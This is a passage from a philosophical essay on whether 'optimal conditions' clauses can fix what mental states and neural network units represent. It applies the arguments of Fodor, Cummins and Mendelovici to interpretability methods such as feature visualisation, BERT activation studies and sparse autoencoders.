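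Most concepts are not observational. Protons, for example, cannot be seen under any conditions. For such concepts, Fodor relied on traces that people can see, such as an instrument reading. *Covariance II* quotes him as saying that it is enough for a mechanism to respond specifically to traces that protons in fact cause, and thereby keep thoughts of protons correlated with protons. Psychophysics specifies the conditions for seeing the trace, and the trace then leads to the thought through whatever theories and inferences connect them.

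### Tree rings and thermometers

The case for the clause is easiest to see in things without minds. A tree normally grows one ring a year, so twelve rings indicate that it lived for twelve years. In a very bad year, it may not add a ring. Suppose a tree lived for twelve years, one of them a drought, and has eleven rings. On the crude causal theory, the rings mean "eleven years, or twelve years with a drought", which is true of this tree. If normal weather fixes what the rings indicate, they mean "eleven years", which is false. A botanist can describe normal weather by rainfall and temperature, so this account of the error uses no semantic terms.

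It would be a stretch to say that a tree makes mistakes, and covariation alone does not make something a representation. Cummins points out that sunburn covaries with exposure to ultraviolet rays without representing it. On the view he takes from Locke, a state must first have the right role in a cognitive system, and covariation then determines what it represents. The tree illustrates only the second of these steps.

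A thermometer is a better model in one respect, because people do say that thermometers are wrong. It also brings out a difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a column of mercury whose height depends on both the temperature and the pressure of the air. Suppose, to simplify, that the height in millimetres is

h = 2T + P,

where T is the temperature in degrees and P is the number of units by which the pressure exceeds its usual level. One day the temperature is 20 degrees, the pressure is 4 units above the usual level, and the column stands at 44 millimetres. If optimal conditions are those with the usual pressure, P is 0, a height of 44 goes with 22 degrees, and the column is wrong by 2 degrees. If optimal conditions are those with a temperature of 20 degrees, the same height goes with a pressure 4 units above the usual level, and the column is right.

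Both clauses satisfy the formula, and neither contains a semantic term. We prefer the one about temperature because people made the device to measure temperature. According to the encyclopedia, the device's function determines which clause applies. Without such a fact, somebody must choose the conditions before the clause gives a definite content.

### Malfunction and poor circumstances

Conditions can be less than optimal because the system is broken or because its surroundings are misleading, and a clause about optimal conditions has to rule out both. Cummins explains the difference with an imaginary machine called LOCKE. A television camera feeds a device that punches a pattern of holes into a card, and the machine compares the card with a stack of master cards that have words on the back. The disjunction problem arises for LOCKE when a cat produces the pattern for dogs.

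A condition requiring only that the machine function properly would exclude a short circuit in LOCKE, and hallucinogenic drugs or electrodes in a person's brain, but it would not exclude most illusions. Cummins's example is the Ames room, a distorted room that looks rectangular through a peephole, so that two people of the same height in opposite corners seem to differ greatly in size. Nothing breaks down in the viewer's visual system. It computes the heights in its usual way, partly on the assumption that rooms have square corners, which this room lacks. Similarly, a detective who draws the most rational conclusion from misleading evidence may arrest the wrong person.

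The clause therefore needs a second idealisation, which excludes poor circumstances such as bad light and trick rooms. This should also exclude cases where someone mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk, since their eyes and brain may be working normally.

### What good viewing conditions leave in

Suppose that optimal conditions include a healthy brain, good light, a short distance and an unobstructed view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests a clause of this kind against its four sorts of unwanted cause. The clause excludes drugs, electrodes and foxes seen in fog. Random quantum events in the nervous system are harder to exclude, because they can occur in a healthy brain in good light. The clause does not exclude the question about Fido, since hearing a question is normal. It also does not exclude intermediate links such as the image on the retina. Better conditions make that image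 accompany the dog more reliably, so they do not favour the dog over its image.

Optimal conditions also fail to exclude some look-alikes. If a person confuses dogs with foxes even at noon and at close range, the encyclopedia suggests that perhaps she never represented dogs as such, and her state means only "member of the dog family". This is reasonable for someone who can't tell the animals apart, but less convincing when nearly everyone makes the same mistake. Most people can't distinguish real gold from a good imitation by looking, yet they still seem to be thinking about gold. A defender could add a chemical test to the optimal conditions for gold, and a close look at the teeth to those for dogs. But the conditions would then differ from one content to the next, so we would have to know what a state represents before we could say which conditions are optimal for it.

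### Why aren't the conditions part of the content?

Two further objections, which the encyclopedia traces to Fodor's 1984 paper, would arise even if the clause excluded every unwanted cause. Suppose that only dogs cause R under optimal conditions. In those conditions every dog is a dog in good light, so R covaries with dogs in good light exactly as it does with dogs. Covariation therefore can't explain why R means "dog" rather than "dog in good light". Adding that R occurs because of the dog doesn't help, since R would disappear if someone switched off the light, just as it would if the dog left.

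The most promising reply is that the light is not specific to R. Good light helps to produce states for cats, trees and faces as much as the state for dogs, while the presence of a dog explains why R occurs rather than another state. A defender could define R's content as whatever makes R occur instead of its alternatives when the background stays fixed. This would exclude ordinary lighting, but not conditions that R needs and its alternatives don't. For example, a dog seen from far away may produce only a state for "some animal or other". A close view then also helps to explain why R occurs, so "dog seen from close up" is again a candidate for R's content.

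A defender might also say that "dog in good light" is the wrong content, because R would then be false whenever a real dog caused it at dusk. That is true, but it assumes that R means "dog", which the clause was supposed to establish.

Fodor's other objection is that even if R means "dog" in good light, it may not keep this meaning in poor light. In poor light R covaries with both dogs and foxes, so the same method could assign it the content "dog or fox" there. Covariation doesn't explain why the clause privileges one set of conditions over another.

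One reply appeals to what happens after R occurs. If R leads to the same inferences and actions at noon and at dusk, treating it as one state with one content makes sense of the person's behaviour. Somebody who calls "Here, boy!" to a fox at dusk seems to be acting on the same thought as when she calls to her dog. This is a good reason to give R the same content at both times, but that content could be "dog or fox". The behaviour favours "dog" only because calling "Here, boy!" suits dogs, so the reply now relies on how R is used to determine its content.

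### Stating the conditions without presupposing content

Cummins argues that nobody can say what the optimal conditions are without relying on the notion of representation. The obvious description, "the conditions in which the system is most likely to succeed", is circular because success, for a system that recognises dogs, means producing a state with the content "dog" when a dog is present.

A list of physical conditions such as light and distance avoids the circle, but it omits something essential if perception is a kind of inference, as many cognitive scientists suppose. On their account, the system uses a large stock of stored information about the world to work out what probably caused the patterns of light reaching the eyes. If that information were false, R would not occur when and only when a dog is there, even with excellent light and perfect eyesight. The optimal conditions must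 therefore include the right stored information, meaning representations with the right content, and content is what the clause was meant to explain.

Barry Loewer (1987), in *From Information to Intentionality*, and Paul Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, similarly argued that whether a person forms a belief depends on what else she believes, and that there seems to be no limit to the other beliefs that could matter. Someone who sees a fox at noon from two metres away may well conclude that it is a dog if she thinks a breeder has just produced a dog that looks exactly like this. Someone else may look at a real dog in the same light and conclude that it is a robot, because she has read that the park is full of them. We could exclude such cases by requiring that the person has no misleading beliefs, but the theory may not use the terms "misleading" and "belief". We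 also cannot list the offending beliefs by their physical form, because almost any belief could mislead in combination with others, and we would never know that the list was complete.

A theorist can try to avoid this problem by starting with states that stored information can't influence and building the contents of other states from them. For example, a receptor in the retina responds to light of a certain intensity whatever the person believes about breeders. Cummins points out that, because the clause says "only when", the sensory facts together with the laws of nature would have to guarantee the presence of a dog, not just make it likely. The concept "dog" would then have to reduce to combinations of simple sensory properties, and Cummins thinks the record of such reductions since Descartes is dismal. The strategy may still work for "red", the case Fodor used it for. Some perceptual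 states seem fairly well insulated from belief, since knowing how the Ames room works doesn't usually make the illusion go away.

Another reply is that the stored information need not be represented. A visual system may work on the principle that solid objects keep their shape as they move, even if no part of the system represents that principle. Cummins answers that much of what perception relies on is learned, and that on the computational account, learning consists in acquiring representations. For example, foreign speech sounds like a rapid, unbroken noise until one knows the language. He adds that covariation can't explain how an unrepresented principle gets into the system, since solid objects presumably keep their shape on Mars too, and that hasn't produced visual systems there.

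Fodor answered that a theory of content doesn't need to describe the machinery. *Covariance II* reports his argument that representations and inferences may well keep thoughts of protons correlated with protons, but that only the correlation matters for content, not how it is produced. We can even pick out the machinery without semantic terms, by pointing to an occasion when a dog caused R and referring to whatever mechanism was at work.

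Cummins compares this with explaining caloric, the fluid that people once thought was heat, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. That identifies caloric but doesn't explain its nature. The comparison may be too harsh, because scientists often identify a thing by its effects long before they understand it, as geneticists did with genes. A more serious problem is how to generalise from the example. On this proposal, R represents dogs if dogs would cause it in circumstances like those of the chosen occasion. Suppose that an hour later, in the same light, a fox causes R in the same person. If the circumstances are sufficiently like the original ones, foxes belong in the content. If they aren't, the proposal needs a rule for which differences matter, and a single occasion doesn't provide one.

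### Friction and shortcuts

Defenders of the clause can point out that physics often uses idealisations. The textbook formula for a pendulum with a small swing is T = 2π√(L/g), where T is the time of one full swing, L is the length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. It ignores friction, although every real pendulum has some. Perhaps philosophers may ignore error in a theory of content in the same way.

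Cummins accepts the formula but rejects the comparison with a frictionless pendulum. Friction and length contribute separately to a pendulum's motion, so a pendulum without friction is still a pendulum, and its period depends on its length in the same way. A perceptual system has limited time and memory, so it relies on shortcuts, such as the assumption that corners are square. These shortcuts cause errors, but the system wouldn't run without them. A system with enough time and memory to do without shortcuts would run a different program, so we can't learn from its behaviour what the states of the original system represent. If Cummins is right, a finite system will still make mistakes under ideal conditions, and a clause that requires R to occur only when X is present will hardly ever apply.

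Wallis (1994), in *Representation and the Imperfect Ideal*, calls this use of idealisation pseudoscientific and contrary to a basic assumption of cognitive science. He says it treats idealisation as "a blank check written by scientists on an unknown bank". The complaint is fair against proposals that mention ideal conditions but leave others to describe them. It applies less well to the narrow case of colour, where psychophysicists have already described much of what those conditions are.

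A defender can also leave the system as it is and idealise the world instead. Optimal conditions would then be those in which the shortcuts succeed, with square rooms and rigid objects, and the system would make no errors there even with limited time and memory. This meets the objection about changing the program. But people can also represent a room as crooked, for instance after walking through it, and that state has nothing to covary with if every room is square. The optimal conditions for judging heights therefore exclude what another state represents, so we again need to know a state's content before we can choose its conditions.

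### Errors in the best conditions

Under any version of the clause, a state can't misrepresent while conditions are optimal, because its causes in those conditions determine its content. Mendelovici (2012) argues in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that some states might be wrong in good and bad conditions alike. A state misrepresents reliably if it is wrong in the same way whenever the same circumstances return. She compares such states to a school test that is reliable, because it gives a pupil much the same score each time, but invalid, because it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure.

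Mendelovici's main example is colour experience. Some philosophers hold that physical objects don't have the colours we see in them. Her argument doesn't require them to be right, only that a theory of content shouldn't rule out their view. If they are right, an experience of red is false even when someone looks at a ripe tomato in perfect daylight. But in perfect daylight the experience occurs together with a certain way of reflecting light. According to the clause, the experience therefore represents this way of reflecting light, and so the experience is true.

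Mendelovici directs her argument partly at theories that define optimal conditions as those in which a state helps its bearer to survive or flourish. This definition is attractive because it uses no semantic terms. She objects that a false state can be just as helpful as a true one if it is reliable. A driver who always sees her car as red can find it in a car park, whether or not anything is really red. Similarly, the difference between the sweet taste of sugary things and the bitter taste of many poisonous things guides us to the right food, even if nothing outside us is sweet or bitter.

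In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, Artiga defends theories that derive content from evolutionary function, but a defender of optimal conditions can use much of the same argument. He first shows how much regular error such theories can allow. Cockroaches have fine hairs that react to moving air and make them flee, and the state that triggers the escape probably represents a predator even though most of the alarms are false. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle among large circles always looks smaller than an equal circle among small ones. A clause about optimal conditions can accommodate both errors by fixing the content of the cockroach's state in still air, where a sudden draught means a predator, and the content of the size experience with circles that stand alone.

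In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) tightens her definition in response, so that whenever the state is used to attribute the property, the attribution must be false. She concentrates on clean cases, in which the state is also useful, stable over generations and firmly connected to some other property that causes it. Colour experience would be a clean case if nothing were coloured.

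Artiga grants that his theory rules such cases out but doesn't think this counts against it. Any theory that gives a sufficient condition for content rules out cases that meet the condition and lack the content, so the objection only restates the theory. This is logically correct, but a crude causal theorist could say the same about foxes, and nobody would accept that as a solution to the disjunction problem. Whether Mendelovici's cases are a problem depends on whether we have independent reasons to take them seriously.

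The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one such reason, also from Mendelovici. Suppose people represent certain objects as intrinsically heavy, a property that nothing has. They would wrongly expect a heavy object to be just as hard to lift on the Moon. This expectation would be puzzling if their state represented only the object's weight on Earth, as the clause implies. A defender can reply that the original state is correct and the error lies in the inference from Earth to the Moon. This reply is possible for weight but harder to give for colour, where the alleged error lies in the experience itself. There, a defender of the clause has to take a view about what colours are.

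### Four tests

The objections suggest four tests for any proposed set of conditions. The description of the conditions must not contain semantic terms, such as "true", "believes" or "faithful". There must be a reason to choose these conditions besides the fact that they give the desired content. The conditions must exclude the unwanted causes, including look-alikes, questions and intermediate links. They must also allow for error, so that the state can occur with the same content when the thing it represents is absent.

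The following table applies the tests to four ways of fixing the content of a state that we would like to mean "dog".

| Conditions that fix the content | No semantic terms | Independent reason | Excludes unwanted causes | Room for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any conditions at all | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Good light, a short distance and a clear view | Yes | Only if a science such as psychophysics supplies the list | Some look-alikes | Yes, in poor conditions |
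| Any conditions in which all background beliefs are true | No | Yes | Some, including foxes that a false belief makes us take for dogs | Yes, if some beliefs are false |
| Whatever conditions allow dogs but not foxes to cause the state | Yes | No | Foxes | Yes, in other conditions |

The last row is the easiest to overlook because its wording is purely causal. Someone who wanted the state to mean "fox" could swap the two animals in the clause, and the new clause would work equally well if there are conditions in which foxes cause the state and dogs don't. Adding conditions can exclude more unwanted causes, but each addition needs a reason that doesn't depend on knowing which causes it excludes.

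## What could count as optimal conditions for a network?

It should be easy to describe a network's conditions without semantic terms. An engineer, unlike a psychologist, can keep every image or text the network receives, describe each one as a list of numbers, and repeat a test exactly. It is harder to find a reason, independent of the engineer, for preferring some conditions to others.

Five candidates seem plausible: the inputs that activate a state most, inputs from the training distribution, clean, well-lit inputs that nobody has tampered with, inputs on which the whole network answers correctly, and the conditions of an idealised network with unlimited data or size. A successful candidate would have to avoid semantic terms, be justified independently, exclude unwanted causes and allow for error.

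### The strongest input

The optimal stimulus for a unit is the input that activates it most strongly, whereas optimal conditions are background circumstances, such as good light, in which many different inputs can occur. To apply a clause about optimal conditions, we ask whether a fox in good light would make the example unit fire. We can't tell from the optimal stimulus, because a fox might activate the unit less strongly and still make it fire. The optimal stimulus might not even show what we take the unit to represent. A close-up of a shaggy brown rug might activate the unit more than any dog does, because it fills the picture with something like fur.

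One could still propose that a state represents whatever is common to the inputs that activate it most strongly. This proposal needs no semantic terms, since the inputs are ranked by the network's own calculations, and it leaves room for weaker responses to be mistakes. Researchers often label units this way. They find the strongest-activating inputs by searching a collection of real photographs or texts, or by constructing an image from scratch, a method called feature visualisation.

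Feature visualisation adjusts an image by the method that attackers use to calculate adversarial noise. It starts from random noise, x, and repeats the step

x ← x + η∇a(x),

where a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x and η is a small number. The gradient ∇a(x) lists how fast the activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. For example, if an active unit reads two pixels directly, with weights of 2 and −1, the gradient is (2, −1). The search brightens the first pixel and darkens the second until they reach the limits of 1 and 0.

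In a later layer, the gradient changes during the search as earlier units switch on and off. The search may then stop at an image that no small change improves, even though a very different image would activate the unit more. Räz (2023) notes this risk in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, and also that an unrestricted search can produce patterns that look like adversarial noise. Olah and colleagues (2017) therefore added restrictions that favour natural-looking images. The result depends partly on these restrictions, which people choose because they like how the images look.

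Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. They took a feather unit and a doughnut unit from the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, and added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from visualisations. They connected these to a new unit, which copied the feather unit for photographs and the doughnut unit for visualisations. The new unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. When the researchers altered the visualisations of the whole last layer in the same way, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

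If the optimal stimulus determined a unit's content, this rewiring would have turned a feather unit into a doughnut unit, which seems wrong because the unit's responses to photographs hardly changed.

Most networks contain no such trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. They asked whether a visualisation for a class, such as cats, activates the same earlier units as photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. Their scores rose only in the last third, so the visualisations mostly activate the final unit through different earlier units than photographs do.

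Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on predicting a unit's activation from its extreme images. Suppose that the activation ranges from 0 to 1, and we know which images produce the two extremes. If we guess 0.5 for every other image, we are never wrong by more than 0.5. No method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that the unit belongs to a neural network, because another unit could have the same two extreme images and behave very differently in between. The proof only concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show that visualisations usually mislead, and they still recommend them for exploration. But a theory of content has to determine whether the unit's response to an ordinary fox is correct, and we can't even infer from the optimal stimulus alone whether the unit responds to the fox.

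### One unit in several collections

Searching a collection of real inputs avoids strange images, but the strongest inputs then depend on the collection. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this for Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran 624,712 sentences through the same unmodified model, drawn from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

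Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated unit 221 in the last layer were questions about the meaning of songs. Among the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event. Among the novels, they described characters taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and labelled the unit accordingly.

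Bolukbasi and colleagues checked how common this was by showing annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the sentences that most strongly activated one of 25 randomly chosen units, the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing its type. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for units, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the random sets. On average, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

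The success of random directions is worrying because nobody chose them for their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain it partly by the fact that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The four collections also occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so each has its own group of similar sentences at the far end. The paper also names overeager annotators as a cause.

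Some of BERT's units may still have a stable relation to something. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily with a unit's activation, and found such a trend in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of unit-word pairs. That share is small, but chance would produce a steady trend for only 1.7 per cent of pairs in a single collection, and for far fewer in all four. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that units which mainly promote one particular next word may behave more consistently. The strongest inputs for the units in that study came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

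To use this candidate, we therefore have to specify which collection the strongest inputs should come from. Choosing from all possible inputs brings us back to feature visualisation, while any narrower collection needs its own justification.

### The training distribution

The obvious choice is the collection of inputs that engineers used to train the network. It easily passes two of the tests. We can specify it without semantic terms, as a list of files, and we have an independent reason to choose it, since these inputs shaped the weights. Here the training distribution only supplies the conditions under which we ask what would cause the state now. Whether the history of training can itself fix content is a separate question.

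This candidate fails to exclude unwanted causes. If the 1,000 images in the earlier test came from the training distribution, so did the 30 foxes and the 14 other things that made the unit fire, and they all count towards its content. The unit can then misrepresent only inputs of a kind that training did not include. On such a theory, the response to an image designed to fool the network would be a mistake, but the response to a fox would not.

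The designers' intentions also matter earlier, when the data are collected. People usually choose photographs for an image classifier because they show the things on a list of labels. The resulting finite set of files doesn't determine a distribution. It could be a sample of photographs in general, of photographs on the internet, or of photographs that look good enough to share, and dimly lit foxes occur at different rates in each.

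Sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that find features in activations, raise the same issue because researchers must choose the inputs that produce those activations. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) describes adding a second autoencoder, trained on text from one field, such as debates at the United Nations, to an existing general one. The addition yielded features specific to that field. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that a feature from one field may have a different function elsewhere, for instance where an expected link between gender and profession no longer holds. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists poor performance under data shift as a limitation of research on network internals in general.

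The random starting weights alone can also change which features an autoencoder learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports one case, with about 131,000 features for a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, in which only 30 per cent of the features recurred when the starting weights changed. Researchers comparing two datasets therefore have to show more variation than this before attributing it to the data. The variation may also matter less than it seems. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recurring features contribute most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions, while the others mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text.

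*FaithfulSAE* (2025) recommends training autoencoders on text that the language model has generated itself, rather than on an outside collection, because autoencoders trained on unsuitable data often capture quirks of the data. A theory of content needs a set of inputs that the network picks out and people don't. This method doesn't fully provide one, because someone still has to choose how the model starts each text and how randomly it selects words. An image classifier can't supply its own images, since it produces only labels. And if a language model often writes falsehoods about foxes, its own text is no better than an outside collection as a guide to when a fox state is correct.

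### What a set of examples leaves open

Even a collection that everyone accepted would not settle what a unit represents. Räz distinguishes the extension of a concept, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which for a network includes some inferential relations, such as cats having fur and being animals. Researchers specify or recognise concepts through examples, which are only part of an extension and so leave the meaning open.

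Räz makes two objections to network dissection, the method that compares the image regions where a unit is most active with known objects. First, the best match comes from a fixed list of concepts, and the right concept may not be on the list. Second, even if people inspect the regions without a list, a region usually fits several descriptions. Where we see an aeroplane, the network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz compares this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that what a speaker points to or reacts to doesn't determine what the speaker's words refer to.

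The same difficulty affects the probes that Kim and colleagues train on examples chosen by the researcher. Räz grants that these probes give the researcher more control, because in principle there is no limit to the number and variety of examples. To separate aeroplanes from shiny tubes, for instance, the researcher can add photographs of pipelines and of matt grey aeroplanes. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz 2022), an earlier version of the argument, also recommends applying several imperfect methods to the same network and trusting the results on which they agree.

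These remedies help when the problem is a lack of variety. They help less when several methods use the same collection of photographs, since all of them will miss a difference that never appears in it. They also don't establish which of the new photographs the unit is right to respond to. Suppose the unit responds to pipelines as well as aeroplanes. Its content could be "shiny tube", or it could represent aeroplanes and be wrong about pipelines. We can use more examples to find out what causes the state, but not to determine which of the unit's responses are mistakes.

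### Good light and the example unit

Clean, well-lit inputs come closest to what philosophers usually mean by optimal conditions. To see their effect, suppose the images in the earlier test divide as follows.

| Light | What the image shows | Images | Images for which the unit fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A dog | 150 | 150 |
| Good | A fox | 60 | 0 |
| Good | Something else | 600 | 14, all rugs |
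| Dim | A dog | 50 | 30 |
| Dim | A fox | 40 | 30 |
| Dim | Something else | 100 | 0 |

In good light, the unit fires for every dog and no fox, so the clause counts its responses to the 30 dim foxes as errors. The 20 dogs it missed were all in dim light too, so they no longer count against the content "dog". The probability of a dog when the unit fires rises from 0.80 to 150/164, or 0.91. But the 14 rugs are as well lit as the dogs, so the clause gives the unit the content "dog or rug". Also requiring outdoor photographs would probably exclude the rugs without mentioning them, but our only reason to add this requirement would be to exclude them.

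Nothing in the network singles out good light as optimal. A dim photograph is a list of smaller numbers than a bright one, and both pass through the same weights. In dim light the unit fires for 30 dogs and 30 foxes, so someone who took dim light as optimal would conclude that the unit represents dogs or foxes and that its firing for rugs is an error. Many classifiers do store the average pixel value of their training images, which engineers subtract from each new image. But that average would be low if the training photographs came from wildlife cameras at night, so it doesn't identify good light. We call light good when it lets people see what they want to see, and designers usually want the network to recognise the same things.

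The requirement that nobody has tampered with the input has a similar weakness. It excludes the invisible noise that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, but not the printed patch that made classifiers label other objects as toasters, because a camera can record the patch as faithfully as it records a dog. We could also exclude objects made to fool a network, but then the conditions would refer to the maker's intentions.

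### Correct answers

Another candidate is the set of inputs that the whole network answers correctly. A program can check whether the network's label matches the one in a file without using the meaning of either, so a list of these inputs need not contain semantic terms. But the reason for choosing these inputs does depend on meaning, since a match counts as a correct answer only because the people who labelled the photographs used the word "dog" for dogs.

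Labels apply directly to a network's outputs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that we know which class each unit in a classifier's last layer should respond to, but not what units in the hidden layers, those between the input and the output, should respond to. Training adjusts a hidden unit only through its effect on the final scores, and many arrangements of hidden units can produce the same scores. If an engineer swaps the labels "dog" and "fox" throughout the data and retrains only the last layer, the network will apply the word "dog" to foxes, but the example unit will respond exactly as before.

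A network can also answer correctly while a hidden state goes wrong. Räz discusses a network, studied by Bau and colleagues, that learned to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars. Some of its units responded to aeroplanes, although "aeroplane" was not among its labels. If a shiny pipe in an empty hangar activated one of these units and the network still answered "hangar", the answer would be correct. The image would therefore fall within the optimal conditions, and the pipe would become part of what the unit represents. Similarly, a fox may activate the example unit, but later units may detect its bushy tail and lead the classifier to answer "fox". The condition then keeps the fox, which is the cause we hoped to exclude.

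Language models learn mostly without labels of this kind, because they are trained to predict the next word of existing text. The correct prediction is the word that somebody wrote, even if the sentence is false. A model can therefore correctly continue a false sentence about foxes without having true states about foxes.

### Unlimited data and size

Larger networks with more training data usually make fewer mistakes, so one might say that a state represents whatever would cause it in a network without limits on size or data. But then the content of a unit depends on a different network. Cummins objects that a mind with unlimited resources would be another system, and this is literally true of networks, because adding data and units produces different weights. We have no way to tell which unit in the larger network, if any, corresponds to the original. Unlimited data of the same kind also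 wouldn't remove the errors that even the best possible classifier makes about blurry photographs.

A more modest idealisation keeps the network as it is and gives the researcher unlimited observations of it. This has mathematical support. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling a unit as the reverse of training. In training, the concept is fixed and we look for a network that matches it, while in labelling, the unit is fixed and we look for a concept that matches it. Suppose that we choose among K concepts by how often each agrees with the unit on n random inputs. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every observed rate of agreement lies within

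r = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n)

of the true rate. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023, so the chosen concept agrees with the unit at most 0.046 less often than the best concept on the list. As n grows, this gap shrinks towards zero.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations well with much less data than researchers now use, but that separate training runs recover the same features more reliably as the data increases.

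In these cases, unlimited data removes sampling error but doesn't determine where the samples come from. Yan and colleagues assume that all inputs are drawn independently from one underlying distribution, and "true rate" means the rate in that distribution. Their example is a unit in a chest X-ray model that seems to represent cloudy areas in the lungs but responds to a hospital's own markings. If, in the chosen distribution, the markings appear on exactly those X-rays that show cloudy lungs, then "cloudy lungs" and "hospital markings" match the unit's responses equally often, however many X-rays we collect.

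The next table compares how the candidates fare.

| Conditions | No semantic terms | Independent reason | Excludes unwanted causes | Room for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest inputs | Yes | In part, but people choose the collection or restrict the search | Not reliably | Yes, in weaker responses |
| Training distribution | Yes | Yes, it shaped the weights | No | Only for new kinds of input |
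| Clean, well-lit inputs | Yes, if a physical description suffices | Only the designers' purposes | Foxes, but not rugs | Yes, in dim light |
| Inputs with correct answers | Yes, if we treat labels as mere marks | Only what people mean by the labels | Not if later layers correct the state | Yes, when the answer is wrong |
| Unlimited data or size | Yes | No, if it changes the network | Not when inputs are ambiguous | Yes, in the actual network |

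### The best case: early visual layers

The clause is more likely to work near the input of an image classifier. There, as in Fodor's case of seeing red, we can describe the conditions in physical terms, and background beliefs have little or no influence. In the usual design, a first-layer unit reads a small patch of pixels and receives nothing from later layers. We can calculate its response to any patch, and no information about dogs or breeders affects it. Räz reports a result from Kim and colleagues that is consistent with this: their probes detected colours and shapes accurately in early layers, but reached higher accuracy on more complex concepts only in later ones. The comparison with Fodor's case is an inference from these facts, and neither Räz nor Kim and colleagues make it.

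As an example, a first-layer unit reads a three-by-three patch of pixels. Its weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right, so its activation is the total brightness of the right column minus that of the left. An evenly lit patch gives 0. If a vertical edge separates a dark left column from a right column whose pixels are each 0.6 brighter, the activation is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the unit counts as firing above 1.5, it looks like a vertical-edge detector.

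A diagonal edge can have the same effect. If it leaves two of the three pixels in the right column bright and the whole left column dark, the activation is twice the contrast, which is again 1.8 at a contrast of 0.9. An experimenter can exclude this cause by keeping the contrast at 0.6, where the diagonal edge gives only 1.2 and the unit doesn't fire. This condition can be stated entirely in numbers, and psychophysicists also often fix the contrast when they study orientation. If this condition is optimal, the unit's response to a high-contrast diagonal edge is an error.

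But we could equally keep the edge diagonal and vary the contrast, and the unit would then detect high contrast. The thermometer that responded to both temperature and pressure raised the same difficulty. We might avoid the choice by saying that the unit represents the difference in brightness between the two columns, which is what it computes. This is probably the least arbitrary content, but the unit could then be wrong only because of hardware faults or outside interference. So even here, the clause describes the conditions clearly but gives us no reason to choose them.

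### Later layers and context

In later layers, the conditions are hard even to describe. Units there depend on everything the earlier layers have extracted, and in a language model a state also depends on the preceding text. This revives the holism objection that whether a dog causes a thought of a dog depends on an open-ended set of other beliefs. If a user writes, "In this story, foxes are called dogs", a later use of "dog" may produce states usually associated with foxes. Excluding all such cases would require that nothing in the text be misleading, which is a semantic condition.

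Experiments confirm that context can make a large difference. Researchers have found directions in language models that correlate with whether a statement is factual. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a statement represented as factual along such a direction at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This happened with information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of generic information mostly stayed the same. Either the direction represents factuality and the model's assessment changes, or the direction never represented factuality but something like "what belongs in this conversation". A test at the start of a conversation can't show which explanation is right.

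Smaller changes of context matter too. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding a compatible adjective to a noun could switch off many of the features the noun had activated. If each feature represented a property of the thing described, one would expect "brown dog" to keep most of the features activated by "dog".

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes a feature that may keep track of whatever a text is currently about. A language model wrote descriptions of the feature from five examples at a time. The descriptions were specific when the examples shared a context, such as genres of speculative fiction or totalitarian ideologies, and vague when the contexts differed, such as lists of related items. Changing the feature's activation seemed to make the model being studied bring up the specific topic. If the feature works like the phrase "the present topic",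 it will appear to represent one topic under conditions that keep the context fixed, and almost nothing under conditions that vary it.

One could stipulate that the optimal context contains no preceding text. This condition is easy to state without semantic terms and would exclude misleading stories. But people mostly use language models with some context, and a state that tracks a topic would have nothing to track if there were no preceding text.

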